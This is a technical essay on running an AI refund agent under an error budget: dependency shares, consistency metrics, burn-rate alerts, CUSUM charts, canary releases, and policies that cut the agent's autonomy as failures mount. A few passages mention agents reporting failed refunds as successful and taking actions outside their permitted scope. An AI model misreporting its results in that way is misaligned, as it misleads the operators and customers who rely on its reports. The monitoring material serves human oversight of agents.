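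### Dividing the budget among dependencies

*The Calculus of Service Availability*, an article by Google engineers (Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues, 2017), proposes a rule of thumb called the "rule of the extra 9": a service that aims for 99.99% availability needs critical dependencies that offer 99.999%. A critical dependency is one whose malfunction makes the service malfunction too. If a team reserves half its error budget for its own faults and divides the other half equally among its critical dependencies, of which a typical service has five to ten, each can fail only a tenth to a twentieth as often as the service itself.

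For example, a service with a 99.99% target may be down for 53 minutes a year. Five dependencies at 99.999% each can use up 26 minutes, which leaves 27 for the team's own outages. The team expects one full outage a year and three that each affect a fifth of the service, which together equal 1.6 full outages. It therefore has about 17 minutes to detect and repair each outage.

The refund agent has five critical dependencies: the language model, the order database, the payment system, the parcel records and the service that delivers its messages. Under the article's rule, the retailer would keep 400 failures for its own mistakes, such as faulty instructions, and each dependency would get 80, or 0.4% of runs. Ordinary databases should easily stay within that limit, but the model would not, because most of the agent's wrong outcomes come from the model's decisions. A more realistic division sets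 a 99.9% success target for each conventional system and leaves the rest of the budget for the model and its instructions.

| Source of failure (invented figures) | Equal shares for dependencies | Realistic shares |
|---|---|---|
| Order database | 80 | 20 |
| Payment system | 80 | 20 |
| Parcel records | 80 | 20 |
| Message delivery | 80 | 20 |
| Language model | 80 | 720, together with the retailer's own faults |
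| The retailer's own faults | 400 | Included above |
| Total | 800 | 800 |

In the second column, the model and its instructions must produce the right result in 96.4% of runs. Better databases would help little, because even perfect ones would free only 80 failures in the budget.

Treynor and colleagues warn against counting a dependency more than once when it appears in several places. If the same model reads the photo, chooses the item and writes the message, it counts as one dependency, and an outage at its provider stops all three steps.

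They also advise making dependencies less critical where possible. If the parcel records are unavailable, the refund agent can pay without checking them (failing open) or hand the request to staff (failing closed). Under the retailer's specification, a handover counts as a good run when a tool is down, so failing closed uses staff time but none of the error budget.

### How correlated errors, retries and checks change the sums

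Correlated errors make a chain of steps more reliable but a set of backups less reliable. If each of ten steps is right 99.6% of the time and the errors are independent, about 96% of runs succeed. If all the errors fall in the same runs, 99.6% succeed.

Backups raise availability. Three copies of some data, each available 99.9% of the time, would in theory give nine nines (99.9999999%). Treynor and colleagues point out that this assumes the copies' failures are uncorrelated, which never happens in practice because one network fault can affect many sites at once. The real figure is far below nine nines, though much higher than three nines. They add that two different systems close together may be a better backup than two copies of one system far apart.

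Retries are also harder to use with agents. Google sometimes sends the same request to three groups of servers and accepts the first response, which works because any of the responses is acceptable. If an agent reports that a failed refund succeeded, nothing triggers a retry. If it makes three attempts anyway, the system needs a way to identify the correct result. The agent may also pay the same refund twice if it retries.

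Agents' failures also cluster by task. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 models 507 business tasks, such as refunding part of an order or changing a hotel booking. Each model tried every task 20 times, and programs checked the resulting records. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts and got 47.5% of the tasks right all 20 times. If every task had been equally hard and every attempt independent, it would have got about 0.03% of the tasks right all 20 times.

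A smaller model in the same test, Qwen3.8-27B, succeeded in 51.7% of attempts. It solved 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time. Retries could therefore raise its success rate to 89% if a perfect check chose among the attempts. But many failed attempts ended normally after the agent had made valid changes to the records, so it was hard to tell from the agent's messages and tool calls which attempts had worked. The researchers also reset the database before each attempt, which a shop with real payments can't do.

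*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found similar clustering when a Claude Sonnet model repeated 87 tasks. About 78% of the variation came from differences between tasks, and only 22% from differences between runs of the same task. Retries can help only with differences between runs. When the agent keeps getting the same requests wrong, the retailer has to identify those requests, then fix the cause or send them to staff.

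Checks before payment are more promising, but they also cause errors that count against the budget. Suppose the parcel check stops 200 of the 250 wrong payments, and the agent then handles those requests correctly. If the check also sends 1% of the 19,000 correct runs to staff unnecessarily, it creates 190 minor errors. The total falls only from 1,000 failures to 990, yet the check is worth about $7,700 per window. If it sent only 0.1% of correct runs to staff unnecessarily, the total would be 819, close to the target.

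### How consistent agents are in late 2026

The 96% target is far above the 66.5% that Claude Opus 5 achieved on business tasks in August. Those tasks were harder than most refunds, because the simulated customers gave some facts only when the agent asked. Still, a retailer shouldn't assume that a leading model will reach 95% by itself. It will probably also need a narrow task, fixed checks and staff for the difficult cases.

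On simple questions, the best models reach the retailer's range. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. The top five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be consistently right across repeated attempts and close variants of a question. Everyday questions should be easier, because the researchers built the test from questions that some model had already got wrong. But the test involved no tools or long conversations, where agents have more chances to go wrong.

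Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. The refund agent judges photos of damaged goods, so the retailer should expect this to be the hardest part of the agent's work to improve.

Two agents with the same failure rate can differ greatly in consistency. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this for each task as:

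outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of attempts that succeed. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that always fails on 4% of tasks and always succeeds on the rest would use exactly the retailer's 800 failures, and so would an agent that fails 4% of the time on every task. The first agent's average score is 1 and the second's is 0.85. The more consistent agent is easier to manage, because the retailer can learn which requests to keep away from it.

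Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models and found that reliability, which combines consistency with other qualities, had improved much less than accuracy over two years of releases. Those models all predate autumn 2026, but newer ones still differ in consistency. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gave agents five attempts at each of a set of programming tasks in code they hadn't seen before. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks in 26.6% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 23.4%, but Astra earned full marks on all five attempts for 15 tasks, compared with nine for Opus.

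The paper suggests that someone who needs a single attempt to be right would value Astra's reliability. But an error budget counts failed runs, and Opus fails slightly less often. Astra's consistency mainly helps an operator who can tell in advance which tasks it always gets right.

### Why one target misleads for mixed work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents speed up the company's own research and where their performance remains uneven. OpenAI estimated that between August and mid-October its agents succeeded without human help in 79% of assignments to monitor training runs and 25% of assignments to write the code that runs finished models for users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

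If half the assignments were of each kind, the overall rate would be 52%, which is far from the rate for either kind. If monitoring grew to 80% of assignments, the overall rate would rise to 68% even if the agents had not improved.

Such shifts can be hard to rule out. OpenAI also estimated that its agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. But The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate.

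The same thing could happen to the refund agent. Suppose 16,000 of its requests are simple and it handles 98% of them correctly, while 4,000 depend on a photo and it handles 83% of those correctly. It will fail 320 simple requests and 680 photo requests, or 1,000 in total. Suppose that the next month it again gets 20,000 requests and is just as accurate on each kind. If only 2,000 of them depend on a photo, it will fail 700 times and meet its 96% target. If 8,000 do, it will fail 1,600 times and miss the target.

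Task types can also differ in whether repeated attempts help. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at each analytical task. In one of its three categories, 11 of 13 agents got no task right all three times, and the best agent did so on only 11% of tasks. An average over all three categories would hide that none of the agents was ready for this type of work.

Google met a similar problem with Bigtable, its storage system. Services that answer users need Bigtable's queue to be nearly empty so it can respond at once, while teams that run large analyses want requests always waiting so the machines stay busy. Google therefore offers separate groups of machines with different guarantees, and the slower kind may cost only 10% to 50% as much as the faster kind.

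The retailer can keep 96% as its overall SLO and add a target for each type of request, such as 98.5% for simple requests and 86% for those with photos. At present volumes, these targets allow 240 and 560 failures, a total of 800. If the number of photo requests doubled and simple requests fell by the same amount, the agent could fail up to 1,300 times and still meet both targets. If it met both but missed the overall SLO, the retailer would know that the cause was a change in its customers' requests, and could decide whether to hire more staff to look at photos.

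## Noticing that the budget is being spent too fast

The retailer has allowed the refund agent 800 failures in 28 days, and somebody should find out when they are running low. Web operators get this warning from the burn rate, which is the observed failure rate divided by the rate the SLO allows. At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts the full 28 days, and at 2 it lasts 14. The refund agent fails in 5% of runs and its SLO allows 4%, so its burn rate is 1.25 and its budget lasts about 22 days. The retailer knew this when it set the target, so it needs an alarm only for when the failure rate gets worse.

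### From a share of the budget to an alert

Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter of the Workbook, first rejects several simple alerting rules. If a service with a 99.9% target alerts whenever more than 0.1% of requests fail over ten minutes, it can send 144 alerts a day and still meet its target. Averaging over 36 hours prevents that, but the alert then keeps firing for about 36 hours after a short total outage. Another rule alerts only after the error rate has stayed high for ten minutes, so it never fires for a service that fails completely for five minutes in every ten.

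The chapter's own method begins with the share of the budget that would justify interrupting an engineer. At a burn rate of 1, one hour uses 1/720 of a 30-day budget, because 30 days contain 720 hours. Using 2% in an hour therefore takes a burn rate of 0.02 × 720, or 14.4. In general:

burn rate = share of budget used × SLO window ÷ alert window

Spending 5% of the budget in six hours gives a burn rate of 0.05 × 720 ÷ 6 = 6, and spending 10% in three days gives 0.1 × 30 ÷ 3 = 1. Google suggests paging an engineer, day or night, for the two faster rates and opening a ticket for working hours for the slowest.

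Each rule checks a long window and a short one, usually a twelfth as long. The long window shows that the failures have used enough of the budget to matter, and the short one shows that they are still happening. The one-hour rule triggers an alert only when the burn rate exceeds 14.4 over both the past hour and the past five minutes. Once engineers fix the fault, the alert stops within about five minutes instead of an hour, and it can fire again if the fault returns.

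### The same rules at a 96% target

A burn rate can't exceed 100% divided by the failure rate that the SLO allows. With a 90% target the maximum is 10, so the alert that pages at a burn rate of 14.4 never fires, even if every request fails. *error budget is all you need part 1* (yair_stark, 2022) calculates that the lowest target at which it can fire is about 93.06%.

The refund agent's 96% target is above that limit, but not by enough to make the pages useful. The table applies the formula to the agent's 28-day window, using the four alerts from SoundCloud's *Alerting on SLOs like Pros*.

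| Alert | Long and short windows | Burn rate, 30-day SLO | Burn rate, 28-day SLO | Refund agent's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page | 1 hour, 5 minutes | 14.4 | 13.4 | 54% (16 of 30 runs) |
| Page | 6 hours, 30 minutes | 6 | 5.6 | 22% (40 of 179 runs) |
| Ticket | 1 day, 2 hours | 3 | 2.8 | 11% (80 of 714 runs) |
| Ticket | 3 days, 6 hours | 1 | 0.93 | 3.7% (80 of 2,143 runs) |

Before anyone gets a page, more than half of the refunds in one hour have to go wrong, or more than a fifth of those in six hours. Google's *How to alert on SLOs* describes the same effect in a test service with a 95% target, where the author had to make 67.2% of requests fail to set off the one-hour alert. (The post gives 6.72 as the burn rate for the six-hour rule, but its own formula gives 5.6.)

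If the agent's failure rate doubles from 4% to 8%, the budget will last only 14 days, but the burn rate of 2 is too low to trigger either page or the one-day ticket. The three-day ticket is too sensitive. An agent exactly on target has about 86 failures in three days, more than the table's threshold of 80, so it would often open tickets even while meeting the retailer's target.

The short windows don't work well either. A five-minute window contains 2.5 runs on average, and if requests arrive at random, about one window in twelve contains none.

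yair_stark proposes comparing the number of failures, instead of their rate, with a share of the budget. For the refund agent, the one-hour page would fire at 16 failures however many runs there were. This is better at night, when six failures in ten runs would exceed the 54% threshold but use less than 1% of the budget. It only partly solves the problem of low targets, though. In yair_stark's example, a service with a 90% target receives a million requests in 30 days, and the alert needs 2,000 failures in an hour. An average hour has only about 1,400 requests, so a total outage would set off the alert only at busy times.

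### When a doubling becomes visible

In an average hour, doubling the failure rate from 4% to 8% raises the expected number of failures from 1.2 to 2.4. That change is too small to notice, because about one ordinary hour in nine has three or more failures anyway. Over a day, the expected number rises from 29 to 57, which is noticeable because ordinary days vary by only about five either way.

A simple rule shows how long the retailer must wait. Suppose it raises an alarm when failures exceed the number expected at 4% by three standard deviations. After n runs, the standard deviation is √(0.04 × 0.96 × n), and the doubling has added 0.04n failures on average. The two are equal when:

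0.04n = 3 × √(0.0384n)

n = 216

The retailer has roughly an even chance of seeing the change after 216 runs, or about seven hours. It needs about 550 runs, or 18 hours, for a nine-in-ten chance. These times assume that the retailer knows immediately whether each run was good.

### Remedies for low traffic

The Workbook describes a low-traffic service that receives 10 requests an hour and has a 99.9% target. The target allows seven failures in 30 days, each using 13.9% of the budget. A single failure in an hour is a burn rate of 100 (the chapter prints 1,000), so it pages an engineer immediately. The refund agent has the same problem with its separate availability target. Each unanswered request uses 5% of a budget of 20, so the rules would send about 20 pages in 28 days, most of them for brief network faults that were over before anyone looked.

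Google suggests making single failures less harmful, for example by saving a request that can't be completed and finishing it later. For the refund agent, this means sending the request to staff, which counts as a good run when a tool is down. Google also suggests lowering the target if a single failure matters less than the budget implies.

Artificial traffic is another remedy. SoundCloud sends simulated requests to check its long-term availability but doesn't page anyone on the results, partly because detecting a low error rate takes so many requests. An agent's operator can generate enough by running many tests at once. If each test costs $0.10 (an invented figure), the retailer could run 550 test refunds a night for $55.

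These tests need test payment cards. Google's *Canarying Releases*, another Workbook chapter, warns that artificial traffic on a billing system can end up charging real customers. The retailer also needs to count the tests separately from its SLI, because successful ones would hide real customers' failures. Like any known-answer tests, they miss faults that the test cases don't cover.

Pooling several agents gives more data per hour. If the retailer had five agents of equal volume on the same model, and the model got worse for all of them, collecting 550 runs would take less than four hours instead of 18. But if only the refund agent's failure rate doubled, the pooled rate would rise only from 4% to 4.8%, and the retailer would need more than three days to detect it. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) found the same problem in an experiment where quality dropped on one topic. A single monitor for all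 topics never detected the mild version, while separate monitors for each topic could detect it with the same amount of grading. The retailer should pool its agents to look for faults in the shared model, and also monitor each agent separately.

The simplest remedy is to lengthen the window, which works fairly well for the refund agent. An alarm set at 45 failures in one day would go off by mistake about once a year if the true failure rate were 4%. If the rate were 8% for a full day, the alarm would go off 96% of the time. At the agent's current rate of 5%, it would go off about twice a month, which is reasonable for an agent that is over budget.

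### Cumulative-sum charts

Repeating an ordinary statistical test after every run to shorten the wait makes a false alarm more likely, because each test is another chance of one. Li tried the usual method for monitoring a model grader, which tests the latest results at the 5% level whenever a new result arrives. It raised a false alarm in 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed.

Sequential tests account for repeated looks at the data. The best known is the cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It was first used in manufacturing, and surgeons now use it to monitor complications. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring language models as the same problem, in which detecting a change sooner means more false alarms.

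The chart keeps a running score that rises with each failure and falls slightly with each success. With θ₀ for the acceptable failure rate and θ₁ for the rate that the operator wants to detect, Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, give the steps as:

after a failure, add ln(θ₁ ÷ θ₀)

after a success, add ln((1 − θ₁) ÷ (1 − θ₀))

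For the refund agent, θ₀ is 4% and θ₁ is 8%. A failure adds 0.693 to the score and a success subtracts 0.043, so about 16 successes cancel one failure. The score never falls below zero, and it sets off the alarm when it passes a fixed limit.

The floor at zero gives the chart an advantage over a graph of the remaining error budget. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, compared the CUSUM chart with a popular surgical chart that adds up expected deaths minus actual ones. A good run on that chart builds up credit, which can hide a later decline. When they simulated six deaths in a row after about 90 ordinary operations, the CUSUM chart was over its limit every time and the other chart only 32% of the time. An error budget also builds up credit, so an agent that has had few failures for a fortnight can fail badly for days before the remaining budget looks low.

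A higher volume of runs needs a higher limit to keep false alarms rare. In one of Steiner and Woodall's examples, with an expected death rate of 5%, a limit of 2.9 gives a false alarm about once in 1,300 patients. A surgeon may take years to treat that many, but the refund agent has 1,300 runs in less than two days. A limit of 8 would give it about one false alarm a year, the same rate as the daily count of 45. The table compares average detection times, again assuming immediate verdicts.

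| Failure rate rises from 4% to | Workbook's pages | 45 failures in a day | CUSUM chart, limit 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | No page | About 22 hours | About 15 hours |
| 15% | Probably no page | About 9 hours | About 4 hours |
| 100% | About 32 minutes | About 1 hour | About 24 minutes |

If the failure rate doubles, the chart detects it about seven hours sooner than the daily count, which avoids about eight extra failures. This gain is modest, and a retailer that finds the chart hard to explain to its staff could reasonably choose the daily count. The gain matters more at a failure rate of 15%, which would use up the whole budget in about a week.

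The chart is also poor at detecting small changes, because the retailer has tuned it to catch a doubling of the rate. If the rate rose from 4% to 5%, the alarm would take about two weeks on average to sound. Regular audits are better at finding such slow declines.

Steiner and Woodall recommend adjusting the score for each patient's risk, and the retailer can do the same for different kinds of requests. If p is the expected failure rate for a request and the chart is set to detect a doubling of the odds of failure, a failure adds ln(2 ÷ (1 + p)) to the score and a success adds ln(1 ÷ (1 + p)), which is negative. With success targets of 98.5% for simple requests and 86% for those with photos, a failure adds 0.68 for a simple request and 0.56 for one with photos. A success subtracts 0.015 for a simple request and 0.13 for one with photos. A week with many damaged kettles would then not set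 off an alarm by itself.

Li uses a different sequential test, based on betting. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and repeatedly bets that quality has fallen. If quality hasn't fallen, the bets can't make money on average, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most one in 20, however often anyone checks. A CUSUM chart will eventually raise a false alarm. The retailer can accept one a year, but the betting test is better for someone who wants to limit the chance of ever raising one.

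### Verdicts that arrive two weeks late

The retailer waits 14 days before it judges a run, so if the failure rate doubles, the first final verdict on an affected run arrives two weeks later. By then the agent has failed another 800 times and used up the whole budget. A better statistical test can't shorten this delay. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a detector fired soon after a model began to worsen if the correct answers were available immediately, but never fired during the simulation if they took a year to arrive.

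The retailer therefore needs faster signals that tend to accompany failure. *DAAF* (2026) uses the share of tool results that contain an error, the share of tool calls that exactly repeat an earlier one, empty final answers, customers' corrections, and abandoned conversations. It cautions that an anomaly during a run doesn't mean the run failed, because the agent may recover. The retailer could also track the share of requests that the agent declines or hands to staff, and payments that don't match a returned parcel.

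*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies CUSUM alarms within a single run, before the outcome is known. An alarm at that point might stop a faulty refund before the agent pays it, whereas a chart of finished runs can only prevent later ones.

A model grader can provisionally judge a run in seconds, but its mistakes add noise. With the grader that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of good runs, the retailer would need about 1,340 runs for a 90% chance of noticing the doubling. That would take nearly two days instead of 18 hours, but still far less than two weeks.

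The grader can also change if its provider updates the model. Li proposes keeping a fixed set of human-labelled examples and having the current grader rescore them at regular intervals. The agent can't affect these old examples, so a change in their scores must come from the grader. When Li replaced one version of a Gemini model with another, the method attributed the change to the grader alone in all 60 trials.

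Some failures don't show up in any fast signal. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) simulated verdict delays of 30 to 180 days on about 590,000 card transactions. A combination of signals that needed no verdicts detected every change in what the transactions looked like, but missed every case where they looked the same and the right answer had changed. The retailer would have this problem if it extended its returns period for Christmas and nobody updated the agent's instructions. Requests, tool calls and refusal rates would stay the same while the agent declined valid refunds.

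There is little evidence for such signals in live services. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 sources that presented a monitoring method or tool. Only nine evaluated monitoring in live production, and 45 included no formal evaluation. The retailer should compare its own fast signals with the final verdicts each month and drop those that don't predict failure. Until then, an alarm from a fast signal should prompt an audit of a few dozen recent runs, but shouldn't count against the budget by itself.

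Google is adding alerts for its cloud products that compare a service with its own usual behaviour and can also use customer feedback. It is doing this because customers use the products so differently that no single fixed threshold suits everyone.

### Canary releases for models and prompts

A new model or prompt can change thousands of runs at once, but the retailer usually knows when one is coming. It can limit the damage with a canary release, which sends a small share of traffic to the new version and the rest to the old one. In Google's example, a faulty version that fails 20% of requests raises the overall error rate by only one percentage point if it receives 5% of the traffic. Engineers have to track the two versions separately, because such a small rise is easy to miss in the total.

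Comparing versions that run at the same time is safer than comparing the weeks before and after a release. If the retailer switched prompts just after Christmas, a wave of returned presents could make a good prompt look bad. A canary doesn't remove this problem entirely. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that conditions may be changing during the comparison and may also have shaped the new version. A prompt written for the Christmas rush could win the comparison in January and do worse in March.

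How long a canary should run depends on traffic. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends sending 5% to 10% of traffic to a new prompt for 24 to 48 hours. For the refund agent, that is 36 to 143 runs, enough to reveal a prompt that ruins a third of refunds but not one that doubles the failure rate. To have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling, with a 5% chance of rejecting a good prompt, the canary needs about 280 runs, which would take four days at 10% of traffic or eight days at 5%.

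The retailer also needs verdicts on those runs. Google advises running a canary for at least as long as one unit of work takes, and a refund isn't fully judged for 14 days. If the retailer released a prompt with an 8% failure rate to everyone and waited for final verdicts, it would cause 400 extra failures, or half the budget. Releasing it to 10% of traffic would cause only 40. Auditors could judge the canary sooner by reading all 280 of its runs, which would take about 47 hours at ten minutes each.

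Each customer should stay on one version throughout. Otherwise an agent using the new prompt could promise a refund, and one using the old prompt could decline it when the customer wrote again, so the failure would count against the wrong version.

Google also describes copying live requests to a new version and discarding its responses. An agent's operator would have to replace the payment tool with a dummy, or customers would get two refunds. The retailer could then test all 714 daily requests at no risk to customers. But this method works best for the first decision in a conversation, because after that the customer is replying to the old version.

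Canaries can't catch changes that the model's provider makes without notice. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes database code from Claude Sonnet 4 that passed every test one day and failed a security test the next, and suggests that the provider changed something. A single failure could also be chance, since the model's output varies. The nightly test refunds would be a better check, because hundreds of runs can distinguish a real change from ordinary variation.

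Providers also struggle to recognise overlapping changes. The three changes that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026 each affected different users at different times, and Anthropic says that together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. It has since promised gradual rollouts for any change that might make the model less capable, with "soak periods" in which a change runs for a while before the rollout continues. The retailer can be similarly careful by making one change at a time, because if two canaries overlapped, it wouldn't know which had caused the failures.

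## What to restrict when the budget runs out

Operators decide in advance what to do if an audit shows that the refund agent has exceeded the 800 failures its budget allows. They record this in an error budget policy, a written agreement on who does what when the budget is nearly or fully spent.

### Google's example policy

Google published an example policy in 2018 for a game service that releases new server code every day and new phone apps every week. Once the service has exceeded its error budget for the preceding four weeks, the team halts all changes until the service is back within its SLO. The only exceptions are security fixes and fixes for "P0" bugs, which are so urgent that everybody drops other work to deal with them.

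The halt limits what the team may release. Other clauses cover what the developers work on in the meantime.

| They must work on reliability if | They may keep working on features if |
|---|---|
| A bug or a procedural error in the service itself used up the budget | A company-wide network problem caused the outage |
| A postmortem (a written review of an incident) finds a way to depend less on another service | Another team's service caused the outage, and that team has frozen its own releases |
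| The team had wrongly left out errors that would have put the service over budget | Load testers or others outside the SLO's scope used up the budget |
| | The team had wrongly counted errors that affected no users |

A single incident that uses more than 20% of the four-week budget requires a postmortem, with at least one P0 task to address the cause. If one class of outage uses more than 20% of a quarter's budget, the team must put a P0 item in its plan for the next quarter. When people disagree about the calculation or the required action, the chief technology officer decides. The policy states that it gives the team permission to concentrate on reliability and isn't a punishment.

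Another Google policy depends more on the cause of the failure. In *Applying the Escalation Policy*, Tipton and Bramley (2018) apply one team's rules to invented incidents. In one, a bad release of another service makes half of all requests fail for an hour. Together with the usual background errors, this exhausts the 30-day budget. If engineers have found the cause and think it unlikely to recur, releases continue. If nobody can find the cause, engineers pause feature releases after a week, normally until the outage is more than 30 days old. The retailer should make the same distinction, because the right response to a failing agent depends heavily on why it is failing.

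### Why a freeze may not help an agent

A freeze makes sense for Google because changes cause most of its outages. But the refund agent fails in 5% of runs even when nobody releases anything. If the retailer froze all changes, the agent would fail another 1,000 times in the next 28 days. It would never get back within its SLO, so the freeze would never end. The freeze would also block the fixes that could end it, such as the check against parcel records, unless somebody classified each one as P0.

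Web services can have this problem too. In another of Tipton and Bramley's scenarios, a faulty change raises a service's error rate from 0.05% to 0.15%, against a limit of 0.1%. Engineers misdiagnose the fault, and by the time their first fixes have failed, two weeks of daily releases have made the change impractical to undo. They stop releases on day 20, when the 30-day budget runs out, but the error rate stays high. By day 60 the service has used its 90-day budget as well. The rate returns to normal only after developers rebuild some of the features.

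An agent can also get worse without any release. In *The One With SLOs*, an episode of Google's SRE podcast The Prodcast, host Steve McGhee described companies that miss an SLO without changing anything, because their customers have started using the service differently. For the refund agent, this could be a sudden increase in photos after Christmas. The model's provider may also change something. Google's exception for another team's faults assumes that the other team has frozen its own releases, but a retailer can't demand a freeze from a model provider. The retailer may have to switch models, which a strict freeze would forbid.

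Alex Hidalgo, a former Google engineer who wrote a book on SLOs, said on the same episode that Google's first two SRE books put too much weight on the choice between shipping features and working on reliability. He called it "not how things work in the real world", partly because some teams don't own the code they are responsible for. Hidalgo now works for Nobl9, which sells SLO software, but his criticism applies well to a retailer that uses somebody else's model.

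The postmortem rule also fits the refund agent poorly. A single incident would have to cause 160 failures to trigger a postmortem, but the agent makes about 36 unrelated mistakes a day, so it could exceed its budget every month without triggering one. The rule about classes of outage is more useful because wrong payments alone use 31% of the budget.

The retailer should therefore freeze new features but keep releasing fixes through canaries. The freeze gives engineers time to work on the failures and avoids adding new faults, but customers need other protection in the meantime.

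### Rollback, narrower tasks, spending limits, approval and suspension

Rollback is the best response when a recent change caused the failures. Microsoft's sample release plan for agents rolls back automatically when the burn rate exceeds 5. With the refund agent's 96% target, that means a failure rate above 20%. The retailer would need a lower threshold to catch a prompt that doubles the failure rate. Rollback also can't recover refunds that the agent has paid.

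Rolling back gets harder when changes come quickly. Google warns that after dozens of changes, returning to the last good version may also remove security patches and bug fixes made since. It recommends switches that turn off one faulty feature at a time, and using AI to write targeted repairs. The retailer could use such a switch to stop the agent from judging photos.

Spending limits can apply to an agent's computing or to the refunds it issues. Microsoft's package can cap computing costs, with sample limits of $2 per task and $100 per agent per day. This stops an agent that is stuck in a loop, but a wrong refund may cost only a few cents to compute. If the retailer lowered the agent's refund limit from $200 to $50, each wrong payment would cost less, although the number of failures might hardly change. A daily cap on total refunds would also limit the losses from a sudden fault before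 anyone had judged any runs.

The other options all use staff time. The table compares them for the refund agent, using invented figures. Staff take ten minutes to handle a refund and get 3% wrong. Reviewers take five minutes to check the agent's decision before it takes effect, and they catch 80% of its mistakes.

| Measure | Wrong outcomes for customers in 28 days | Staff hours in 28 days |
|---|---|---|
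| Freeze on changes | 1,000 | None |
| Staff handle all requests with photos | 440 | 667 |
| Staff approve the decisions that the grader flags | 280 | 154 |
| Staff approve every decision | 200 | 1,667 |
| Suspension, with staff handling everything | 600 | 3,333 |

Requiring staff approval only for flagged decisions looks like the best option, but that depends on how accurate the grader is, and the grader in this example is invented. If it had GPT-5 mini's error rates, staff would spend 337 hours on approvals and 656 wrong outcomes would still reach customers. A retailer with a grader like that would do better to stop the agent from handling the photo requests.

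Suspending an agent carries its own risks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that stopping an agent can preserve safety but prevent it from completing its task. If the refund agent were suspended, customers would still want their money, and staff would have 119 extra hours of work a day. If the retailer no longer employs enough people to do that work, many requests will go unanswered.

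### Tying autonomy to the remaining budget

Instead of waiting for the budget to run out, an operator can adjust the agent's autonomy level (how much it may do without a person approving it) as the budget shrinks. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, propose this as part of a broader scheme for governing companies' agents. The name stands for the four fields they draw on: control theory, complex adaptive systems, supervisory cybernetics and engineering operations. Their error budget is the usual one, counted in decisions:

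B = (1 − SLO) × N

Here N is the number of decisions the agent makes, so with one decision per run, B is again 800 for the refund agent. Invented facts, policy breaches, actions outside the agent's permitted scope and cost overruns all count against the budget, alongside ordinary failures. A second formula sets the autonomy level at time t:

a(t) = g(remaining budget at time t)

The function g must never give an agent less autonomy when it has more budget left. Operators expand the agent's scope while plenty of budget remains, move towards human review as it shrinks, and stop all expansion when it runs out.

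The formula leaves most of the policy open. If half the budget is left, the retailer could require approval for half of all refunds, or for none until the last failure. Even a rule that never changed the agent's autonomy would satisfy the mathematical condition. The operator still has to choose the thresholds, decide what to restrict at each one, and make sure failures are counted correctly.

Telukunta and colleagues haven't published a test of this rule. Their three studies classify 62 incidents, compare the features of 22 tools and score 35 companies' deployments from public documents. None compares agents whose autonomy depended on a budget with agents whose autonomy was fixed. The researchers write that they have run the mechanisms behind their principles on large companies' platforms, but they give no results for this rule.

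All 35 deployments scored in the lowest maturity band, while tying autonomy to a live error budget is a practice in the highest band. Some deployments may still use such a rule, because the scoring treated anything undocumented as absent. Every deployment scored low largely because none showed evidence of monitoring how agents interact.

Google has a more developed practice for the AI agents that help run its own systems. It defines five autonomy levels, which the table illustrates using refunds as an example.

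| Level | Google's agents | A refund agent at the same level |
|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | People investigate, decide and act | Staff handle every refund |
| L1, assisted | The agent investigates and suggests a cause | The agent recommends a decision, and an employee carries it out |
| L2, partial autonomy | The agent acts after a person approves its plan | The agent prepares a payment and makes it once an employee approves |
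| L3, high autonomy | The agent acts alone in specific, well-defined situations | The agent pays simple refunds up to $200 by itself |
| L4, full autonomy | The agent handles a whole incident and changes its approach if the first attempt fails | The agent also resolves disputes and corrects its own mistakes |

An agent starts at L2 when it can first change live systems. It moves to L3 or L4 only for particular kinds of incident, and only after a sustained, statistically significant success rate against cases that human experts have verified. Google's AI Operator, which responds to alerts, works at L3 for minor incidents and at L2 for critical operations. The retailer could likewise promote its agent for simple refunds long before it trusts the agent with photos.

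Google also assesses the risk of each action an agent proposes. Error budget status is one input, along with current releases, active incidents and the time of day. If the risk is high or the live system is behaving unusually, a separate control program downgrades an L3 request to L2 and asks an engineer to approve it.

The error budget here seems to be that of the service the agent is about to change, whereas CASE's budget measures the agent's own mistakes. Both are useful. If the payment system were already failing, the retailer might want to require approval for large refunds, even those issued by an agent with an excellent record. Google's downgrade affects one action at a time, so the agent can keep doing safe work.

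Google reports that in controlled comparisons, AI-generated hypotheses about the cause of an incident cut the average time to contain it by 10%. It gives no such figure for the automatic downgrades, so nobody outside the company can tell how many bad actions they prevent or how often they interrupt engineers unnecessarily.

### A policy for the refund agent

The retailer's policy combines a feature freeze with gradual limits on what the agent may do. The limits are invented and apply to a rolling 28-day window.

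| Tier | Begins at | What the agent may do | What the team does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Below the limits for caution | Pays refunds up to $200 without approval | Releases features and fixes through canaries |
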